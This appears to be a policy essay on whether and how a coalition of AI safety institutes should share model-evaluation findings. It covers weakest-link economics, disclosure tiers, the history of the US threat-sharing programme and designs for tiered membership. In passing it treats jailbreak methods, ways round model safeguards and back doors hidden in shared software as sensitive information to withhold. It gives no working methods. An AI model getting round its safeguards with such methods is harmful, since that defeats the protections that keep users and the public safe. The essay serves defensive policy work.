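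Economists call protection a weakest-link good if its level depends on the least protected party. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed that people's contributions to a public good add up. His counterexample was a low-lying island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall. If nine sections are 8 metres high and one is 3 metres, the sea comes in at 3 metres. In a correction, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote this rule as X = min *xᵢ*, where *xᵢ* is each person's contribution and X is the protection everyone gets. Only raising the lowest section improves the island's protection.

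Hirshleifer contrasted this with a best-shot good, whose level depends on the largest single contribution. Finding a flaw in a model or a program is close to a best-shot good, because one institute with excellent testers can do it for everybody. Repairing the flaw is closer to a weakest-link good. A coalition with the best testers can therefore still be harmed by the flaws they find if the people who run the weakest systems never hear about them.

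The weakest-link rule exaggerates the danger in most cases. A criminal who breaks into a poorly defended bank doesn't automatically get into every other bank, and a well-run network can contain an attack that arrives from a partner. Members therefore need to estimate how much an outsider's failure would affect them.

### When does withholding a finding pay?

Suppose members gain an advantage worth 2 by withholding a finding, perhaps because secrecy persuades another state to join and share their costs. If an outsider then fails to stop an attack, the damage that spreads to members costs them 5. Let *p* be the amount by which secrecy raises the chance of that failure. Withholding pays only if

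2 > 5 × *p*, so *p* must be less than 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

If secrecy raises the outsider's risk from 10% to 30%, members expect to lose 1 and still come out 1 ahead. If the risk rises to 60% instead, they expect to lose 2.5 and would do better to share.

The 40-point limit makes secrecy look safer than it usually is, because the example has only one outsider. If there are ten outsiders and members lose 5 for each one that fails, withholding findings benefits members only if it raises each outsider's risk of failure by less than 4 points.

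The calculation also leaves out the outsider's loss. If the outsider loses 20 from the failure and members lose 5, secrecy benefits the world as a whole only when it raises the risk by less than 8 percentage points. Between 8 and 40 points, secrecy benefits members but does more harm than good overall.

The members may also disagree about whether to share a finding. Suppose the host state receives the whole advantage of 2 but bears only 1 of the damage of 5. It would gain from secrecy even if secrecy raised the chance of the outsider's failure from zero to 100%, while the other members would together lose 4. The state with the most power over a finding may therefore have the least reason to share it.

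Outsiders, like members, benefit from a finding only if they can act on it. Adrian and colleagues warn that institutions in poorer countries may install patches late even when suppliers send them to everyone. To protect themselves, members might therefore have to send money or engineers along with the report.

### Which safety knowledge is a public good?

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and nobody can be kept from benefiting from it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at Oxford, Concordia AI, Tsinghua University and other institutions, considers whether AI safety fits this description. It separates the good itself, a world where AI systems are safe and reliable, from the tools that help produce it. A government can keep a tool private even though everybody would share the resulting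 safety.

They find features of a public good in several kinds of safety knowledge:

- **Technical tools.** Open-source test software and safety protocols keep their value however many people use them.
- **Scientific understanding.** Knowledge of what AI can do and how it fails becomes more valuable as more people contribute, though the expertise to apply it is concentrated in a few places.
- **Institutional practice.** Countries can adapt one another's safety procedures and plans for responding to incidents, but they may have to compete for the people who can carry them out.

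Governments can withhold test findings for a time, and a warning that reaches outsiders after an attack is of little use to them. Blomquist and colleagues argue that safety knowledge eventually spreads even if its owner restricts it for a while. That may be true over several years, but it doesn't make a new finding a public good today. Calling test findings a public good is therefore partly a proposal about how governments should treat them.

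The main drawback of sharing, according to the paper, is that safety work often improves capabilities too. For instance, a better understanding of a model's inner workings could help people both supervise the model and build a more powerful one. The researchers list types of work they think can be separated from capabilities, such as incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms, and types they think can't, such as research on making models more reliable. Evaluation is on both lists, with frameworks for assessing safety properties on the first and those that require sophisticated AI reasoning on the second. The distinction is therefore least helpful for evaluation, which produces most of the information a testing coalition handles.

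They also fear that companies would invest less in safety research if they had to pay for it and give away the results. And if everybody is responsible for safety, the few developers and states that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid blame. The researchers suggest using trusted intermediaries or withholding sensitive details, but they present their paper as a research agenda and don't work out how either would work in practice.

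### What openness can cost

Some findings would help attackers or rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work would advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or let a partner do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. The paper argues that rivals could cooperate more easily on written safety protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems than on evaluations or shared infrastructure.

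Bucknall and colleagues' main concern about evaluations is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Testers who don't do this may underestimate a danger, but a tester who publishes a new elicitation technique could improve every model in the world, including those used by criminals. For example, Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and that developers later built the instruction into some products.

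They also describe a case where it made sense to share with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had these locks, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A safeguard for AI models could meet both conditions, but a working method for defeating safeguards wouldn't.

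Suppose, in the earlier example, that the outsider also has a 10% chance of leaking the finding to attackers, and that a leak would cause members a loss of 8. Withholding the finding then avoids an average loss of 0.8, on top of preserving the members' advantage of 2, so members benefit from withholding it until doing so raises the outsider's risk by 56 percentage points.

Developers might also provide less information if institutes passed it on. Suppose a developer gives an institute ten findings a year in confidence, each worth 3 to members as a group and 2 to outsiders. Members get 30 and outsiders get nothing. If the institute shared everything and the developer cut back to six findings, members would get 18 and outsiders 12, for the same total. Any larger cut would leave the world worse off than secrecy. But Anthropic gave AISI early access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two months after AISI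 published its results on Mythos Preview, so publication doesn't seem to have ended cooperation.

The remaining objection is free-riding, in which a state benefits from something and leaves others to pay for it. If a test costs 12 and is worth 3 to each of ten states, none will pay for it alone, even though together they would gain 30. Excluding states that don't contribute would solve this. Blomquist and colleagues note an exception when one state gains enough to pay for everything itself. If the test were worth 15 to Britain, Britain would run it even if others read the result for free. Britain's habit of publishing AISI's work suggests that this is roughly its position. Free-riding matters more for contributions that a big institute can't easily make itself, such as finding people to check a model's answers in Kiswahili.

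### How much should evaluators publish?

The Network's members haven't settled what information to share. They agree in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. But the same post lists "What information should be shared, and what should not?" as an open question, because openness about methods could help people reproduce dangerous capabilities.

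That July, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's essay on "selective disclosure", *What information should AI evaluators share?*, proposed making transparency the default, with different levels of detail for three audiences. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments could get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer might need full details of a weakness to repair it.

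The Canadian institute suggests that evaluators could send jailbreak methods securely to trustworthy parties with an established role in safety, such as the Network's members. This supports withholding methods from people who might misuse or leak them, but not from every non-member, since some outsiders may be more careful than some members. A coalition that withheld methods from a reliable non-member to make membership more valuable would need another justification.

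The Canadian institute favours withholding a large share of test questions, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, and keeping back only a few therefore offers little protection. Similarly, the Network's (NAAIMES) *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk. But it excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, so it offers no guidance on the methods that are hardest to publish safely.

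The table sorts the main kinds of information by whether safety alone can justify withholding them.

| Information | Does safety justify withholding it? | What outsiders should still get |
|---|---|---|
| Test software, standards and general methods | No | Everything |
| Results for released models | Rarely | Scores, limits and the model's name |
| Private test questions | Yes, while the test is in use | Scores and an account of how the questions were made |
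| Techniques that bring out dangerous abilities | Yes | A description of what the model did |
| Ways round a model's safeguards | Yes, at least until a repair | Notice of the weakness and how to limit the harm |
| Unrepaired software flaws | Yes, until a patch is available | Temporary protective steps |
| Signs of an attack under way | Only if they would expose a source | The signs themselves |
| Unreleased models | Yes, if wider access would add to the risk | An outline of the test results |

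### Can everyone get the warning while access stays restricted?

AISI published its results on Mythos Preview while Anthropic limited the model itself to selected organisations. Defenders can use a success rate to judge how worried they should be, and publishing it doesn't show attackers what to do. Thurnherr warns, however, that a forecast of how criminals could misuse a model may give them a reason to try to get hold of it.

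A general warning that withholds the details can also be the best choice for members. Suppose complete secrecy is worth 2 to them but raises an outsider's risk by 30 points, which causes them an average loss of 1.5. Their net gain is 0.5. With a general warning, they might keep 1.5 of their advantage and raise the outsider's risk by only 10 points, for a loss of 0.5 and a net gain of 1. But if the warning were so vague that the outsider's added risk stayed at 30 points, their net gain would be zero, and they would do better to say nothing.

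Warnings about software flaws are the hardest to write, because even naming the faulty program may reveal the flaw. Before a patch exists, it would be safer for the coalition to tell people what to do, such as taking a certain type of server offline, without saying what is wrong with it. Attackers could still learn something from that, and some recipients would ignore an instruction without evidence. Once the patch is out, the coalition can explain much more, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch anyway.

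A warning also needs someone to receive it. *Safer together*, an article written shortly before the Network's first meeting in 2024, proposed that the institutes set up protocols for emergency communication with one another. But most countries have no such institute, so the Network would have to contact their cybersecurity agencies or bank supervisors, which may never have worked with an AI tester.

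## How could a coalition make shared information worth joining for?

A coalition can only share what its members contribute. Every member gains from the others' reports, but a member that writes one reveals a weakness, uses staff time and may annoy a developer. Suppose a coalition has ten members, and each report loses its author 2 points and gains each of the other nine 1 point. If everybody reports, each member gains 9 points and loses 2, for a net gain of 7. A member that stays silent while the rest report keeps all 9. Each member does better by staying silent whatever the others do, so if all ten reason this way, nobody reports and nobody gains anything.

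Reporting vulnerabilities can put the reporting country at risk. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit. Other governments probably run some of the same software and would like to see the list. But if Britain shared it before finishing the repairs, it would reveal its own weaknesses to them.

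### The decline of an American sharing programme

The United States has tried to solve this problem at home with Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that its cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs under a 2015 law. AIS passes threat indicators between participants' computers. Federal agencies, companies and some foreign governments take part voluntarily, and a participant can receive indicators without supplying any.

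The table gives figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the inspector general (DHS OIG) of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
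| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In a 2024 report, the inspector general attributed the 93% fall in sharing between 2020 and 2022 to two causes. First, a federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. That agency had supplied about 9 million items, so its departure explains almost all of the drop from 2021 to 2022. Second, CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants, and it had paused its outreach without explanation, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

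The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided. A single cybersecurity company that joined in March supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. If that company leaves, the number of shared indicators will collapse again.

Free-riding can't fully explain this, because people who get something useful for free normally keep taking it, and two thirds of AIS's participants left. Many may have found the indicators hardly worth receiving. DHS OIG (2022) had found that most of them lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. When the inspector general later asked 135 participants for their views, only ten replied. They called the service useful, but they were probably among its keener users.

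A testing coalition could make the same mistake by counting reports. A member could meet a quota with thousands of trivial findings, so it would be better to count the findings that other members used. Microsoft's early-warning programme for security firms offers a more direct incentive, because members that share their own threat data get longer notice of flaws. In the example of the ten members, a silent member would do better to report if staying silent meant more than a 22% chance of losing the others' reports.

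### Legal protection for those who share

Companies are also more willing to report a threat if nobody can use the report against them. The 2015 law exempts such sharing from antitrust rules, preserves legal privilege and keeps business information confidential, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The law lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. It is now due to expire on 11 December 2026, and the House of Representatives has passed an extension to 2035 as part of a defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Senate hadn't begun debating its own version of the bill by early November.

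Business groups warned that another lapse in the cyber information sharing law would endanger the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). But the 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Companies may have expected Congress to restore the law's protections retroactively, as it did in February 2026, so a brief lapse is weak evidence of what would happen if the protections ended permanently.

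An international coalition would have a harder job, because a developer that reported a flaw to ten governments would face ten legal systems. Members could promise not to use a developer's report to the coalition as evidence for penalizing that developer. The EU AI Office would find that promise hard to make, because it is a regulator and can't easily ignore a breach it has read about.

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second among all priorities for importance, but only sixth for cost-effectiveness. The lower ranking fits experience in the United States, where one service costs about $1 million a month and depends on a single company.

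### Two proposals for tiered membership

A coalition can limit leaks and reward effort by sharing more with some members than with others. In 2024, Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed three tiers for the Network.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What it would receive | What it would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute | Votes, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | Part in all activities, help with running the Network, strong cybersecurity |
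| Associate | Countries whose safety work is at an early stage | A place in working groups, some resources, a seat without a vote | Work for the groups, relevant information |
| Observer | Other countries, international bodies, universities, companies | Some projects and selected resources | Expert advice |

Even core members wouldn't get unreleased models through the Network. Adan and colleagues advised against that for the time being because they thought the material too sensitive even for some core members. They also expected companies to prefer choosing their own partners, particularly since one member of the Network regulates them. And the Network has no leverage over companies, whereas the British and American governments can press those based in their territory. These are good reasons, but without unreleased models the core tier would have little exclusive information, and a core member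 would mainly gain votes.

CSIS, a think tank in Washington, also proposed giving members more say over the Network's direction if they contributed more money, staff and expertise. It expected Britain and the United States to lead on that basis. New members would first have to demonstrate a minimum level of expertise, and countries that fell short could work with the Network through bodies such as the OECD or the G20. CSIS suggested starting with exchanges of researchers, which are fairly cheap, and warned that some institutes may face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models.

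Influence is a reasonable reward for a state that wants to shape testing standards, but it does little for one that wants to protect its hospitals. The United States already has more influence over model access than any vote in the coalition could give it.

Both proposals also base a member's place largely on its capacity, which is a poor guide to whether it can keep a secret. A small institute with only translators to offer may be more discreet than a rich one. A coalition would do better to use a member's security record to decide how sensitive the material it receives can be, and its contributions to decide how early it receives that material.

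In December 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening up AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Few people know what form it will take, and it would need American and Chinese approval, according to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. If AISI helps any country that asks, countries outside a coalition will be safer, but the coalition will have fewer exclusive benefits to offer its members.

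### Turning access into a right

These tiers are worth little if a supplier can cancel the benefits at will. A coalition could try to make access more dependable in four ways.

| Arrangement | What a member could claim | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed notice period | Access a set number of days before release | The developer and the host state |
| Continuity clause | Notice, reasons and a time limit if access stops | The host state above all, and the developer |
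| Developers as parties | A contractual claim against the company | Each developer, every member and, in practice, the host state |
| Seconded testers | A place on a joint testing team | The host institute, the developer and the officials who vet staff |

A **fixed notice period** is the simplest to check, because both sides can count the days. It would also prevent a developer from meeting its early-access commitment by handing over a model the evening before launch. But companies dislike holding back a finished product while competitors launch theirs. They would probably want an exception for minor updates, which would then have to be defined.

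Under a **continuity clause**, the host state might promise 30 days' notice before it ends access, a written reason, and time for the institute to finish tests it has begun. No host state would give up the right to act in an emergency, so the clause could make withdrawal slower and more awkward but not impossible. That might still lower the risk enough to make the investment worthwhile. In the earlier example, a state spent 4 to use access that returned an average of 3.5 over three years, because it had an even chance of losing access each year. If the clause cut that risk to 20%, the average return would rise to about 4.9. The average return exceeds the 4 spent at any yearly risk below about 38%.

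The legal form of the American promise would affect how long it lasts. A president can sign an executive agreement alone, but a successor can usually withdraw from it just as easily. A treaty would be harder to abandon but would need the support of two thirds of the Senate, which seems unlikely for a promise to give other countries early access to America's best models.

Making **developers parties to the agreement** would bind a company that might otherwise choose to leave an institute out. It would also protect a company that wanted to cooperate. If officials informally asked it to withhold access, it could reply that it had a contract and would need a formal order to break it. Developers might accept this in exchange for one set of tests instead of ten. But an export ban would still override the agreement, because contracts commonly excuse parties from obligations that the law forbids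 them to meet.

**Seconded testers** would work beside the host state's staff and see results as they came in. *Safer together* recommends personnel exchanges to pass on knowledge, but warns that relying on a partner's institute could be damaging if politics ended the cooperation. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada agreed in October to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The June export ban would still have shut out a British tester in Washington, but only after they had seen some of the results.

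### Adding benefits that last longer

A coalition could also combine information with benefits that don't go out of date in weeks, such as computing power or training. In November 2026 Britain and Norway said they would explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, defence and AI testing together, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Several members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, signed a declaration that month on protecting the technology behind AI, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). A state that is waiting for a data centre has a reason to stay through a year with few useful test findings. But it would be staying for the data centre rather than the information, and if the United States supplies both the chips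 and the models, the state could lose both in one quarrel. Training is safer because nobody can take back the skills that testers have learned.

### A three-tier design

The following hypothetical coalition has fourteen members, including the host state. It combines the security test, the contribution rule and a fixed notice period. All its numbers are illustrative.

| | Testing members (3) | Response members (5) | Alert members (6) |
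|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | The model, on the developer's systems, and all results | Findings and protective steps, but no working attack methods | A general warning with advice |
| Days before release | 28 | 14 | 3 |
| Yearly duties | Supply testers, run tests for everyone, vet staff | Check answers in their own languages, report incidents, tell the testers how they used each finding | Staff a contact point day and night, report incidents |
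| Penalty for a leak | Six months without models | Six months on alert terms | A year without early warnings |

The testing members spend the first two weeks testing, then send their findings to the response members, who have two weeks to act. On release day the coalition publishes an outline for everyone. If it learns of an attack under way, it warns all states at once, including non-members. The United States already does something similar. According to Wiley Rein, domestic sharing about Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, led to warnings for 80 other countries.

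A state enters the testing or response tier by passing a security inspection and keeps its place by doing its duties. A member that does nothing for a year drops a tier. Kenya could qualify as a response member by writing fraud tasks and checking answers in Kiswahili, even if it never ran a model. Canada could also start in the response tier and move up once it had a testing record.

With the decay formula and seven-week half-life used earlier, two weeks' notice of one finding is worth about 1.8 units. Six findings a year would give a response member about 11 units. An alert member's three days' notice is worth at most 0.4 units per finding, or a little over 2 a year, so its duties must be very light. In both tiers, a state should join for the information only if the information is worth more than the burden of its duties.

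The penalties are weaker than they look because the coalition may not be able to trace every leak. A response member would lose about 4.4 units from six months on alert terms. If the coalition could trace only 30% of leaks, the expected penalty for leaking would be about 1.3 units, which wouldn't deter a member that stood to gain more than that. The coalition could trace more leaks by giving each recipient a slightly different text, so that a leaked copy pointed to its source. If it could trace 90% of leaks, the expected penalty would be about 3.9 units. The coalition should also shorten the penalty for a member that reports its own accidental leak within a day, because a developer can respond only to a leak it knows about.

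The timetable has a more serious problem. The June executive order allows the American government 30 days. If the coalition's 28 days came after that, a developer could have to hold a finished model for 58 days. That is longer than the seven weeks a model typically leads Epoch AI's index, so few developers would agree. The two periods would have to overlap, and the American government would have to accept that its partners start testing before it has finished.

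### Would the design survive a veto?

Suppose the White House repeats its reported request of September 2026 that American officials test new models before foreign institutes do, and a developer complies. The developer doesn't open the accounts 28 days before release, so the two foreign testing members have nothing to test. The response members then get no findings two weeks later unless the Americans choose to share theirs.

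The notice period alone would be useless, because the developer would break it at its own government's request. A contract with the developer would help slightly more, because the company could insist on a formal order, and the administration would then have to use its legal powers openly against allies. The June ban shows that the administration is prepared to do this, and it could keep an order limited to unreleased models in place for longer.

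A continuity clause might help most if it allowed a pause of up to 14 days, which would give American officials some time to secure their own systems first. The foreign testers would then have two weeks left before release. If they used one week for a shorter test, response members would have one week to act on the findings, worth about 0.95 units, or roughly half the usual amount. The White House might find 14 days too short for major repairs. But if it refused any limit, allies would have reason to suspect that it wanted to keep control of access for its own sake, and they could decide not to build expensive institutes that depend on that access.

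The members could also ask for a rule that when the host state blocks access to a model, its testers must still send the others a written summary of the dangers and the protective steps to take. The United States could then keep the model to itself while hospitals elsewhere still got a warning. It might refuse to share even the summary until it had repaired its own systems.

The damage from a veto depends mostly on how long it lasts. Suppose four of the six yearly findings come from unreleased American models and two from models already on sale, which the coalition can test without permission. A veto of a few weeks might deprive a response member of one finding and reduce its yearly gain from about 11 to 9. A year-long veto would reduce the gain to 3.6. A state that puts the burden of its duties at 5 would stay under the short veto but leave under the long one. Even 3.6 overstates the gain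 from joining, because outsiders can also test models on sale.

The other members have few ways to retaliate. They could stop sending their reports to the United States, but it has the models and its own testers. They could also tell their ministries not to buy any model the joint team hadn't tested. That wouldn't matter to a company that was keeping its model for American organisations anyway.

A more practical protection is to link what members owe to what they receive. If a veto halves the findings in a given year, the members' duties could also fall by half, and their testers could use the freed time to test released models or train other members' staff. A state whose duties normally come to 5 would owe only 2.5 that year. It would still have lost access to the American models, but it would be able to wait for that access to return.
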